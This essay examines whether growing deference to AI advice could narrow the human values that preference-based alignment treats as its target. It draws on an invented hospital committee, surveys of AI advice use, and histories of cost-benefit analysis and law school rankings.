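# How Reliance on AI Judgments May Change the Human Values That Alignment Aims At

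## What it would mean for AI advice to narrow human values

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Most alignment methods use human values, or human preferences that stand in for them, as the target. But people also ask AI systems for advice, including about what matters and what they ought to do. Over years, that advice could change the values used as the target.

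An invented case illustrates this kind of change. A hospital ethics committee has seven members, including a surgeon, a nurse, a chaplain and a retired teacher from the town. Doctors bring it cases they cannot settle alone, such as whether to keep ventilating a man of 84 whose children disagree, or whether to operate on a woman who once said she wanted to die at home. The hospital buys an AI system that reads each file, estimates survival and cost, and recommends a course of action. The system has a good record, and the committee follows its recommendation on every hard case for ten years. In the first year, the members argued about what the patient had asked for, what the family could bear, what a doctor had promised and who else was waiting for the bed. By the tenth year, they discuss only the odds of survival and the cost, and they no longer think anything else is relevant to the decision.

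### Values, preferences and deference

A value is something that a person or an institution treats as important across many situations. Respect for a patient's wishes was one of the committee's values in the first year, because it came up in case after case and conflicted with other considerations. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as surgery over hospice care for this woman this week, and observers often infer it from choices or ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, makes a similar distinction between guiding principles that hold across situations and shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. A preference can change while the values behind it stay the same. If a new scan shows that the woman's tumour has spread, the committee may rank hospice care first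 for the same reasons it had favoured surgery. A passing attitude is even less stable than a preference. After one feeding tube goes badly wrong, for example, the members are wary of feeding tubes for only a month or two.

Most hard cases set values against each other, so a person's judgment depends a good deal on their value priorities, the relative weight they give to different values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect people giving advice, notes that these priorities change with context, whereas a person's underlying hierarchy of values usually changes slowly, over years.

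Deference is adopting another's judgment instead of forming one's own. The committee has deferred since it began to vote the recommendations through, but that alone doesn't prove harm. Sharma and colleagues note that children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to cede authority to someone else. Deference becomes a problem when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with a person's own values. A committee could in principle defer for ten years and keep every value it began with. One way to find out whether this committee's values had changed would be to switch the system off. If the members went back to arguing about wishes and promises, they had only stopped doing the work themselves, but if they asked for the survival odds and the price and then had nothing left to discuss, their values had changed.

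### Shift and narrowing

A value shift is any change in value priorities. If the committee had come to give more weight to patients' wishes and less to the surgeon's reputation, that would be a shift, and probably a good one. Narrowing is a loss of range, and it can take three forms.

AI advice might narrow human values by reducing the number of considerations a person weighs, so that a nurse who used to weigh six things now weighs two. It might also make people's values more alike (convergence), so that a surgeon and a chaplain who disagreed for years now reach the same verdict for the same reasons. Or people may come to hold their values in coarser terms. A retired teacher who once understood "dignity" to mean that staff call a patient by name, close the curtain and let the family stay the night might now understand it as a quality-of-life score from one to five. This last form is closest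 to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified, ready-made version of a value takes over someone's reasoning.

These forms of narrowing can occur separately. Suppose the chaplain gives half the weight to the patient's wishes and half to religious duty, while the surgeon gives half to survival and half to cost. If years of talk lead both to weigh all four equally, their values become identical, yet each weighs twice as many considerations as before. Suppose instead that the chaplain ends up considering only religious duty and the surgeon only survival. Each has lost half of their considerations, but their values still don't overlap. Coarsening can happen without either change. The teacher's concept of dignity can become coarser even though the teacher gives it the same weight as before and still disagrees with the surgeon about it.

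So evidence for one form of narrowing is not evidence for the others, and evidence of a shift in values may not be evidence of narrowing. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 200 US adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Those who had discussed the dilemma with a chatbot moved, on average, towards values that serve personal interests, compared with people who had read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers did not detect any convergence. Both findings can hold because a group's average can shift while its spread stays the same.

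### Preference-based alignment

Preference-based alignment means training or designing AI to satisfy preferences that developers learn from human choices, ratings or behaviour. For chatbots the usual recipe starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, which is not enough to make it helpful or safe. People then read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of such picks the developers train a second model, the preference model, which gives any response a score. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

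P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. In the last step, the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the separate preference model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Developers now also add training data that they generate from written principles, though according to Sharma and colleagues human feedback still plays a central part.

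In this recipe, the alignment target, or what developers want a system to match, is a record of what people preferred. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They trace the habit to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that what people do reveals what they value. They also observe that current methods treat preferences as static and largely the same from person to person. Smart and colleagues are open critics of the field who chose and scored the papers themselves, so another team might count differently. But their point about static preferences doesn't depend on the count, because it follows from the recipe. Training adjusts the chatbot to fit the human picks, which serve as a standard outside the system, and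 no step accounts for the chatbot changing the humans.

In the hospital, that assumption could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that the supplier retrains the system every year on the committee's ratings. In the first year, the members mark down a recommendation that ignores what the patient asked for, but in the tenth they mark it up. The system's approval score has risen, even though its advice has become worse by the committee's original standards. The effect on preference-based targets in general is a larger problem, but it arises only if advice does change people's values.

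### How many people ask AI for advice

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). How many of them want advice is much less certain, because estimates vary with how the question is worded and who answers it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) draws on consumer surveys and usage data to estimate that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice.

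*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which included help with important decisions, and 25% for deep conversation, for example about religion and morality. That 31% is roughly a fifth of all respondents. The share in the whole country is probably lower, because the respondents came from an online panel on which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

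American figures are lower. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of US adults as users of AI for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 38% had used it for personal advice in the previous six months, or about one US adult in ten. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, likewise found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support, rising to one in five among adults under 30.

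Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% asked what the user should do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. The other 24% included law, parenting and personal development as well as ethics and spirituality, so openly moral questions were a small share. That share probably understates how much advice involving value judgments people get, because whether to take a better-paid job far from an ageing parent counts as a career question.

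In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants consulted a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, though a sample that small shows only that heavy users exist. Some people also treat AI as an authority. Christianity Daily reports a November 2025 poll of 1,514 US adults in which 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's.

None of these figures measures deference. Zheng and colleagues found, in two studies with 695 Americans in all, that people who pray and attend services more often also ask chatbots for moral advice more often, mainly because they ask for moral advice more often in general, from sources that are neither AI nor religious. For them a chatbot seems to be one adviser among several, unlike in the case of the hospital committee. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closer to measuring deference. Of the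 participants who talked with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, about 76% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. But a person can follow a chatbot's exercise plan without any change in their values.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed about how far people should defer to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is the safer driver, it makes little sense for people to keep driving. Alexandr Wang,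 who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The executives may disagree less than the quarrel suggests, but they are treating deference to AI as something people will soon have to decide about.

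The hospital committee fits badly into Amodei's distinction. Each recommendation is a task in which the AI receives a file and returns an answer. But ten years of accepted recommendations amount to a policy on whom the hospital treats, and no one on the committee voted to hand that policy over to the AI.

### What would have to be shown

To show that AI advice narrows human values in a worrying way, researchers would need evidence that the advice changes values, that the change lasts, that it reduces the range of values people hold, and that the people affected would not endorse it on reflection.

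Showing that AI advice has narrowed people's values requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The committee might have come to dwell on cost because the hospital's budget shrank or the chaplain retired. The popularity of AI advice doesn't prove its influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people deciding how much to give to charity discussed it with a chatbot, another participant or no one. They preferred the chatbot's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they gave. One conversation about one donation is a weak test of what ten years of advice might do, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI advice changes people's values.

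The evidence on lasting change is thin so far. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely faded by the next task, which participants did without AI. Someone who consults a chatbot every day may never go long enough without it for such a shift to fade, or may get used to the advice and stop being influenced by it. A study of a single session can't distinguish between these possibilities.

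Different forms of narrowing need different measures of range. Researchers could count the considerations in the committee's written reasons, or compare members to look for convergence. Coarsening is the hardest form to detect, because a questionnaire with a fixed list of values already puts them in coarse terms. The retired teacher would tick "dignity" in both the first year and the tenth, so the questionnaire would show no change.

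Endorsement matters because losing a consideration is sometimes an improvement, as when a committee stops counting a patient's wealth or race. Some people would similarly defend considering only survival and cost, since money the hospital spends on one patient can't be spent on the next. It is therefore fair to ask whether the members would endorse the change on reflection, but it is hard to know which members to ask. Members in the tenth year would answer using the values that are in doubt, while members in the first year would not have seen what a decade of cases might have taught them.

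## Cost-benefit analysis and the priorities of government agencies

No one has yet observed a committee that relied on an AI system for ten years, so evidence about slow changes in values has to come from other institutions. Some of the longest records come from US government agencies that had to justify their projects by cost-benefit analysis. In this method, analysts put a money value on a project's good and bad effects and compare the totals. Engineers developed it for dams and canals, and officials later applied it to regulation and social policy. The historian Theodore Porter has studied why agencies adopted it, and the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman has studied what happened to the government's aims as this kind of economic reasoning spread.

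### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds levees, harbours and flood-control dams. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the Corps had little need for standard methods early in the twentieth century because people usually accepted its figures on its authority alone. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes a patronage system in which the congressional committees supervising the Corps consisted of members who wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked hard at the calculations.

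The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to take part in flood control if the benefits, "to whomsoever they accrue", exceeded the estimated costs, and if people's lives and social security would otherwise suffer. The first condition became a pass-or-fail test that required a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one, while the second had no unit of measurement. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), which reprints the Act's wording, reviewed the Army Corps of Engineers' methods almost seventy years later and described the first condition as the strict decision rule.

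The ratio depends heavily on how analysts treat time, since a dam costs money now and prevents floods for decades. They shrink future benefits by a discount rate, r, so that a benefit B arriving in t years counts today as

B / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3%, preventing $100 of flood damage fifty years from now is worth about $23 today, but at 7% it is worth a little over $3. Two honest analysts who use different rates can therefore disagree about whether the same dam is worth building.

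Porter finds that the Act caused no abrupt change in how the Corps worked. The larger budgets that came with it mattered just as much, because they attracted stronger opponents. By about 1940, electricity companies were attacking public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads were attacking canals that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had previously been cosy. The utilities complained that the Corps's estimates ignored how demand for power varies over the day. The railroads made the Corps explain how it forecast traffic and which interest rates it assumed. These opponents rarely won, but after their questioning the Corps found it much harder to defend its discretion.

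A fight between two federal agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit. But the agencies counted benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

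Uniform rules seemed like the only way to avoid another such fight. In 1946 the agencies set up a joint subcommittee to find principles they could all accept. Its report, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, came out in May 1950. According to Porter's chapter, negotiation alone could not produce uniformity, so the agencies tried to ground their makeshift techniques in economic theory. They also hired more academic economists to apply the techniques.

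### Calculation as a response to distrust

Porter argues that agencies replace judgment with calculation because other people distrust their judgment, not because calculation is more accurate. The order of events supports him. The Army Corps of Engineers was calculating costs and benefits long before 1936, but it worked out detailed rules only after powerful outsiders began to dispute its results.

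Porter explains the logic with the example of income tax. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or it could let experts decide what each person owes. The experts might do better than the tax code, but people would soon suspect them of favouritism, so tax authorities write thousands of rules instead. American accountants met the same pressure in the 1920s and 1930s. Leaders of the profession argued that figures mislead without an expert's interpretation, and they largely lost to regulators who wanted standard categories. Porter concludes that economists who do cost-benefit analysis have influence only because others assume they exercise no discretion.

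Comparisons with better-protected groups support the same conclusion. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the British campaign group The Corner House, notes that American engineers were easier for politicians and rival agencies to challenge than French or British engineers were. Porter's book ends with high-energy physicists, who are highly skilled in mathematics but rely on personal knowledge of one another when they decide whose results to believe.

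Standard rules could also be wrong. An article in the magazine Resources describes how the Corps estimated the savings from shipping goods by barge. The Corps compared the rates that barges and railroads charged, when it should have compared the costs of carrying the freight. The gap between rates and costs was different for barges than for railroads. The Corps began to overhaul its procedures only in 1960. Still, Porter's thesis is about why agencies adopt calculation, not whether it makes their decisions better or worse. The utilities had selfish reasons for bringing up the daily pattern of demand, but taking it into account would still have improved the estimate.

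### Health insurance and the rise of efficiency

Porter's history is mostly about how officials argued, while Berman's book *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) is about their aims. It claims that efficiency displaced equality and rights in much of US policy. Her summary of the book, *The Limits of "Thinking like an Economist"* (Berman, 2022), describes an "economic style of reasoning" that uses simple models to weigh costs, benefits and trade-offs. In her view the style has values of its own, chiefly efficiency, choice and competition, though people often take it to be neutral. Two groups brought it to Washington between the 1960s and the 1980s. Analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, took it to the Defense Department and then into social programmes, while economists who studied industries took it to law schools and to the agencies that police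 monopolies. A review of the book in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the people who built the style into government were mainly economists appointed by Democrats, so a Republican takeover can't explain the change.

In the 1970s, the Democratic Party's platform called for universal health insurance with the government as the single payer. Its advocates argued that medical care was a right and that everyone should be in the same programme, for moral as well as political reasons. These arguments dropped out when efficiency became the measure. The most efficient programme limits help to people with low incomes, since others can buy insurance themselves, and makes patients pay part of each bill so that they have a reason not to overuse care.

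Democratic proposals moved in that direction. *At Jacobin*, Mason's review of Berman's book, traces them from Alain Enthoven's "consumer choice health plan" under President Carter, through the Clinton plan of 1993, to Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act of 2010. Each tried to fix failures in the insurance market. Some Democrats still wanted a single-payer system in Obama's time, but according to Berman, insiders generally agreed that it was unrealistic and would fail to keep costs down. The law that passed was not very different from what Richard Nixon, a Republican, had proposed in 1974. The people drafting the plans were no longer much persuaded that a sick person has a right to care, whatever the effect on total spending.

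### Did officials' values change?

Neither history establishes whether officials came to value different things or only learned to justify decisions differently. A planner who wants a dam to save a poor valley from flooding may write about crop prices because the form has a box for them, even though the planner's values have not changed.

Much of the evidence from the water agencies fits this reading. On the Kings River, where large and small farmers were also fighting for advantage, each agency's method favoured the purpose it already served. Environmentalists did something similar. According to the economist H. Spencer Banzhaf, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog EconoSpeak (2014), the Sierra Club, a conservation group, pressed for high discount rates to block development. High rates made dams look bad, so the club's support for them presumably did not mean that its members had come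 to care less about the future.

*The Sociology of Quantification* (Berman and Hirschman, 2018) recounts Robert Saldin's case study of the CLASS Act, a scheme for long-term care insurance. Congress included it in Obama's health law purely to improve the official estimate of the law's cost. Members would pay premiums from the first day but could claim nothing for five years, so the scheme looked lucrative over the estimate's ten-year period. Over forty years it would have cost $2 trillion. The administration never put it into effect. The estimate did change what was in the law, but the people who added the scheme still had the same goal, which was to pass health reform.

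*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) comes closer to separating changes in judges' language from changes in their decisions. It examines a two-week economics course, partly funded by business and conservative foundations, that trained almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Places were first come, first served, and the course was oversubscribed for years, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. The study compared judges' rulings before and after the course. Appeal judges voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 to 17 percentage points more often afterwards, which would not have happened if they had learned only a new way to justify their decisions. The change in votes lasted, while the increase in economics language, measured across the whole sample, faded.

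This is good evidence that more than the wording changed. But in some versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already moving before they attended, and Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges signed up as their views were changing. Even a real change in votes need not be a change in values. A judge who learns that a regulation costs more than it seemed to may vote against it while caring about workers as much as before. The sentencing results are just as ambiguous. Trial judges who took the course later sent more offenders to prison, though the rise for drug crimes was smaller and not statistically significant. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs. The judges may have changed their minds about what punishment is for, or about whether prison deters burglars.

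An agency's values can also change when it hires people with different values, even if nobody changes their mind. The economists that the water agencies recruited may already have cared about efficiency when they joined.

Historians could tell these possibilities apart with the right records. If only the justification changed, officials' diaries, private memos and early drafts should still discuss the old considerations, and the records should show analysts reworking the figures for favoured projects until the projects passed. If beliefs changed, the records should show officials returning to their old positions when new evidence arrived. If values changed, the old considerations should be missing from private papers too. Staff lists would show how much of the change came from new recruits.

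The best evidence would come from relaxing the rule, the equivalent of switching off the hospital committee's AI system. Something like this has now happened at the Corps. A December 2024 rule, still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corps of Engineers Agency Specific Procedures* in June 2026, requires its planners to aim for the greatest net public benefit, including environmental and social effects that they can describe only in words. If planners start to recommend projects for reasons that their old reports left out, they had probably held those reasons all along. If their choices stay the same, either their values had changed or their superiors care little about the new wording.

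Official reports may be a poor record of what an agency's planners considered. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2026), from the office that audits the government for Congress, examined projects that the Corps sent to Congress from 2020 to 2025. The Corps had decided that only 30% needed a plan to make up for harm to wildlife and habitats. For the others, the law requires the Corps to document its finding that no plan was needed, but its reports generally did not state this finding clearly. A later reader could not tell from them whether the planners had judged the harm to be small or had never considered it.

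### When measurement widens what counts

Before the Corps had strict rules, patronage influenced which projects it built. Members of Congress got dams for their districts, and areas without an ally on the right committee could be left waiting. Compared with patronage, a rule that counts benefits "to whomsoever they accrue" widens the set of people whose interests matter, at least formally. Porter, quoted by the National Research Council, called the 1936 Act one of Congress's heroic efforts "to control its own bad habits".

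People used figures against favouritism long before the Corps did. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, recall that Cicero, prosecuting the Roman governor Verres for corruption in 70 BC, asked his audience to put up with dull figures because they showed indecent profits from tax collection. His sums were suspect, but they gave his listeners something to check. Trusting officials' judgment has also failed. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of Porter's book, contrasts American rules with the closed and informal British style of regulation. It blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on the complacency of a government that had not even built a database of affected herds.

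Measurement can also bring a neglected harm into view. After an oil spill, it is easy to count the fish that boats failed to catch. But many people who will never visit the coast still care that its whales and seabirds survive, and a calculation based on market losses would leave out their concern. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency that assesses such damage, requires polluters to pay for these "non-use" losses as well, and according to the National Research Council the policy has withstood a challenge in court. Economists estimate the losses by asking people what they would give up to prevent the harm. This adds a previously excluded concern to the assessment by putting it on the same dollar scale as other losses, a process that sociologists call commensuration. The result is coarse, because a dollar figure leaves out why someone cares about a whale they will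 never see. The Council also reports a worry that people asked about one species may really be expressing concern for nature in general.

A group can gain in the same way. New Jersey replaced bail hearings, which had kept poor defendants in jail because they could not pay, with assessments informed by a risk formula. Its jail population fell by about 20% in six months, though the formula can't explain the whole drop because the state was also ending most cash bail at the time. Berman and Hirschman think even a biased formula was probably an improvement, given how badly the old system treated the poor.

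In the water agencies, the narrowing seems to have come mostly from making one number decisive, which economists themselves objected to. Banzhaf (2023), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis*, describes how the federal Water Resources Council introduced a version of the method with several objectives in the 1960s, starting a long dispute about whether economists should rank the objectives or leave that to elected officials. In 1996 eleven prominent economists advised agencies to use the analysis without being bound by it. The Corps went on using a strict test. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* explains that the Corps asked Congress to authorise a project if the benefits to national economic development exceeded the costs. The National Research Council objected that such a test leaves out who gains, how uncertain the estimates are, and whatever money can't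 measure, such as biodiversity.

### What historical cases can establish

Cases like these are useful for showing how a change happened and in what order. Porter shows that disputes came before the detailed rules, which is evidence against the idea that economists invented the method and then imposed it on the engineers. Berman names the offices through which a style of reasoning entered government, and the arguments that lost influence afterwards.

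The Corps and the health insurance debate can't show how often such changes happen, because calculation was already known to matter in both cases. Berman and Hirschman warn that scholars focus too much on the most prominent numbers and overlook the many that have little effect. One of the books they review, by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, found that official indicators of human trafficking mostly went unused because no one had built an audience for them.

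A single history also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Another chapter of the National Academies report on the Corps explains that American water planners had made efficiency an ideal between 1890 and 1920, so the 1936 test can't have created that ideal. In an essay excerpted by Bunk, the historian Landon Storrs argues that the economic style rose partly because of the Red Scare, the anti-communist campaigns of earlier decades. If those campaigns had already made it dangerous for officials to talk about equality, equality might have faded from policy without economists' influence. Berman writes that the style reinforced a conservative turn in politics, and does not claim that it was the only influence.

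Critics of cost-benefit analysis have tried to fill this gap by working out what the method would have recommended in the past. Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued that it would have blocked environmental decisions that almost everyone now approves of. *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Carlin 2005), by an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, disputed their case. Such arguments are hard to settle because someone has to choose the prices and the discount rate for an analysis that nobody carried out at the time. The study of judges has a firmer comparison, because judges who had not yet attended the course show roughly what the others would have done without it. But it measured how two weeks of teaching affected individuals, which is very different from how decades under a rule affect an entire agency.

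## Law school rankings and the goals of law schools

The history of the water agencies rests largely on papers left by officials who can no longer explain what they cared about. Sociologists had a better chance to ask such questions at American law schools. U.S. News & World Report began ranking the schools every year in 1990, so a decade later many deans and professors had worked both with and without the rankings. In Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, an interview about this research, the sociologist Wendy Espeland recalls choosing law schools partly because long-serving staff could compare the two periods.

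Espeland and her colleague Michael Sauder published their main findings in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), which draws on 136 interviews with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited law schools. Reactivity means that people change what they do because someone is measuring or judging them. For example, a law school that learns its rank may change whom it admits. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007), a longer account of the same project, adds short interviews with 93 prospective students and a comparison with business schools.

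These interviews have weaknesses. Some schools refused to take part, and the people who agreed may have had stronger complaints than the rest. The Law School Admission Council funded the research, and it sends everyone who registers for its admissions test a letter criticising the rankings, signed by most deans.

### How U.S. News scored law schools

The magazine's first list, in 1987, was an opinion poll. U.S. News wrote to 183 deans, heard back from 96, and published the 20 schools that appeared most often in the deans' top tens. By the time of the study it used a formula with four parts, each first put on a comparable scale:

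score = 0.40 × reputation + 0.25 × selectivity + 0.20 × placement + 0.15 × faculty resources

Reputation came from surveys of legal academics and of lawyers and judges. Selectivity covered new students' test scores and college grades and the share of applicants a school rejected. Placement mainly measured whether graduates found jobs, and faculty resources included spending and library size. U.S. News then set the top school's total at 100 and scaled the others in proportion. If Yale earned 22 points and the University of Alabama 10.4, Alabama's published score was 100 × 10.4 / 22, or about 47. From 1993 to 2003 the magazine listed the top 50 schools in order and divided the other 130 or so into three lower tiers.

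The editors chose the weights, and other weights would have been just as defensible. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor, built a website where students could set their own, and small changes rearranged the order considerably. Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton nevertheless found that one factor, a school's median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), could by itself account for 90% of the differences in rank. A later article, *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, gives the LSAT's official weight as only 12.5%. Both figures can be right, because schools with high-scoring students also tend to have strong reputations and good employment figures. A school can also change its median LSAT within a year by admitting different students.

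### How a small gap in rank becomes a real one

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that starts out false but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Espeland and Sauder argue that rankings work this way, often starting from an almost meaningless difference between schools.

Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, reconstructed the scores of all the ranked schools and found that they formed a bell curve. Most schools were crowded in the middle, where a tiny change in score could move a school several places or into another tier. Schools moved often, but little of this movement reflected any change in teaching. In a typical year about 68% of the numerically ranked schools changed position, and of the 130 schools that were not in the top 50 throughout the period, only 29 never changed tier.

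Applicants then act on the new rank, because they can't easily judge a law school's quality from outside and a drop from 23rd to 28th seems informative. A school that has fallen gets fewer strong applicants, so its next class has lower test scores, which count against it in the next year's ranking. One administrator whose school had dropped from the second tier to the third said that students and employers asked why they should bother with a third-tier school.

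A lower ranking can also reduce a school's funding. A dean told the researchers that professors dismiss the rankings as "a bunch of hooey" until their own school drops. Then the trustees ask why they should pay for a school in decline, and alumni become reluctant to give. If the budget shrinks, the school may lose teachers or scholarships. The lower rank may have begun as an accident of measurement, but it would then describe the school fairly.

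The reputation surveys are a third way the rankings could influence later rankings. Few professors or judges know much about 190 law schools, so they may rely on last year's list when they fill in the survey. Stake argued in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation* (2006) that the surveys collect echoes of U.S. News instead of independent professional opinion. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* also found such an echo. But an earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck found that reputations were durable, and that a fall in rank one year did not lower a school's reputation score the next. The effect might build up too slowly to show in Schmalbeck's comparison. Over longer periods, though, it is harder to tell whether a lower reputation score echoes the rankings or correctly reflects a decline in the school.

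### What the admissions data show

Interviews can show that deans feared a downward spiral, but not that one existed. Sauder and Lancaster tested for one using admissions records from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years, so that fixed traits, such as its location or a famous tax law programme, would not affect the results. They also adjusted for national rises and falls in law applications.

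Within the top 50, each place a school rose in the rankings brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points and the share of accepted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Schools responded by lowering their acceptance rate by about 0.2 points per place. Top-50 schools received an average of 177 more applications than fourth-tier schools, but applications did not clearly differ among the three lower tiers. Rank had little effect on tuition.

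At two schools, for example, applications moved in the same direction as the ranking. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 rankings, and the next year its applications fell by 379, from 1,915 to 1,536. Top-tier schools were losing about 9% of their applicants at the time, so perhaps 170 of the 379 would have been lost anyway. The University of Akron rose from the fourth tier to the third in 2000 and gained 88 applications, roughly 35 more than it would have gained at the average rate for schools that stayed in the fourth tier.

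The evidence for a spiral is weaker than the evidence that applicants respond to rankings. Sauder and Lancaster found that a rise of one percentage point in the share of high-scoring applicants improved a school's later rank by about half a place. A rough calculation from this and their other estimate suggests that when a school falls ten places, that share drops by about 1.3 points, which later lowers the school's rank by about another two-thirds of a place. This effect turns a fall of ten places into a fall of nearly eleven, and the next round adds almost nothing. Falling budgets and reputations could add more, but Sauder and Lancaster did not measure those effects.

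A chance fall in rank could still matter even if it didn't lead to further falls. Last year's rank predicted this year's almost one for one, so a school that fell could expect to stay near its new rank, with somewhat weaker applicants than before. The data also can't completely separate the effect of rank from other changes. For example, hiring a popular dean might have both raised a school's rank and attracted more applicants. Sauder and Lancaster call the effects modest, but argue that they mattered because administrators noticed every one of them and spent money on marketing and scholarships in response.

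### What happens to goals that the formula leaves out

A law school's score is another case of commensuration, like the dollar value that economists put on whales after an oil spill. Before the rankings, one school might have been known for training public defenders and another for its tax scholars, with no particular reason to call either one better. The rankings give both schools a score, which places one above the other.

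The formula also implies exchange rates between the things it measures. With weights of 40% for reputation and 15% for faculty resources, a school that loses one unit of faculty resources can make up for it by gaining three-eighths of a unit of reputation. A dean with a limited budget faces this trade whenever the school must choose between hiring a teacher and mailing glossy brochures to the people who fill in the reputation survey, though hardly anyone would defend it if asked directly. Sauder and Espeland found that administrators consistently described rising spending on this kind of marketing, even when they doubted it was productive.

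A factor with no weight in the ranking formula has no effect on a school's score. The Law School Admission Council's letter complained that the rankings left out the quality and accessibility of teachers and the diversity of students and faculty. A school could improve all of these without rising in the rankings. Its staff would know about the improvement, but they would have no number to show trustees, who were asking about numbers.

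Combining figures can also hide a difference that used to be plain. U.S. News later added a measure of graduates' debt. According to BestColleges, John Manning, then dean of Harvard Law School, pointed out that a school can lower its graduates' debt by giving more financial aid or by admitting more students rich enough not to borrow. An applicant who sees only the debt figure can't tell which a school has done.

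These effects were strongest for what law schools call "access" schools, which serve marginalised groups and aim to admit people who would otherwise have little chance of becoming lawyers. Many of their students have low test scores, so a school that fulfils this aim lowers its own rank. Espeland recalled in the 2021 interview that U.S. News could have treated schools with different missions separately, but used one formula for all of them.

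A small example shows why such a school might start turning these students away. Suppose five students have LSAT scores of 146, 149, 151, 156 and 160, so the median is 151. If the school replaces the student who scored 146 with one who scored 157, the median rises to 156. Replacing the same student with someone who scored 150 would leave the median at 151. The formula therefore gives the school no reason to look for the most promising person among its low scorers. Replacing a low scorer raises the median only if the new student scored above it, and the increase is the same even if the rejected student would have become the only lawyer in a small town.

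Students with high scores usually have other offers, so schools use scholarships to attract them, which has shifted scholarship money from need to test scores. If the access school has $60,000 to award, it could give $20,000 each to three admitted students who can't otherwise afford to come, which wouldn't raise its median score, or it could offer the whole sum to the applicant who scored 157. Deans told Espeland and Sauder that their schools had shifted from need-based to merit-based aid, and that the LSAT now counted for much more in admissions. Colin Diver, a former dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, made the same claim in the New York Times. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, quotes Diver as saying that these practices favour wealthier applicants, often at the expense of poorer ones.

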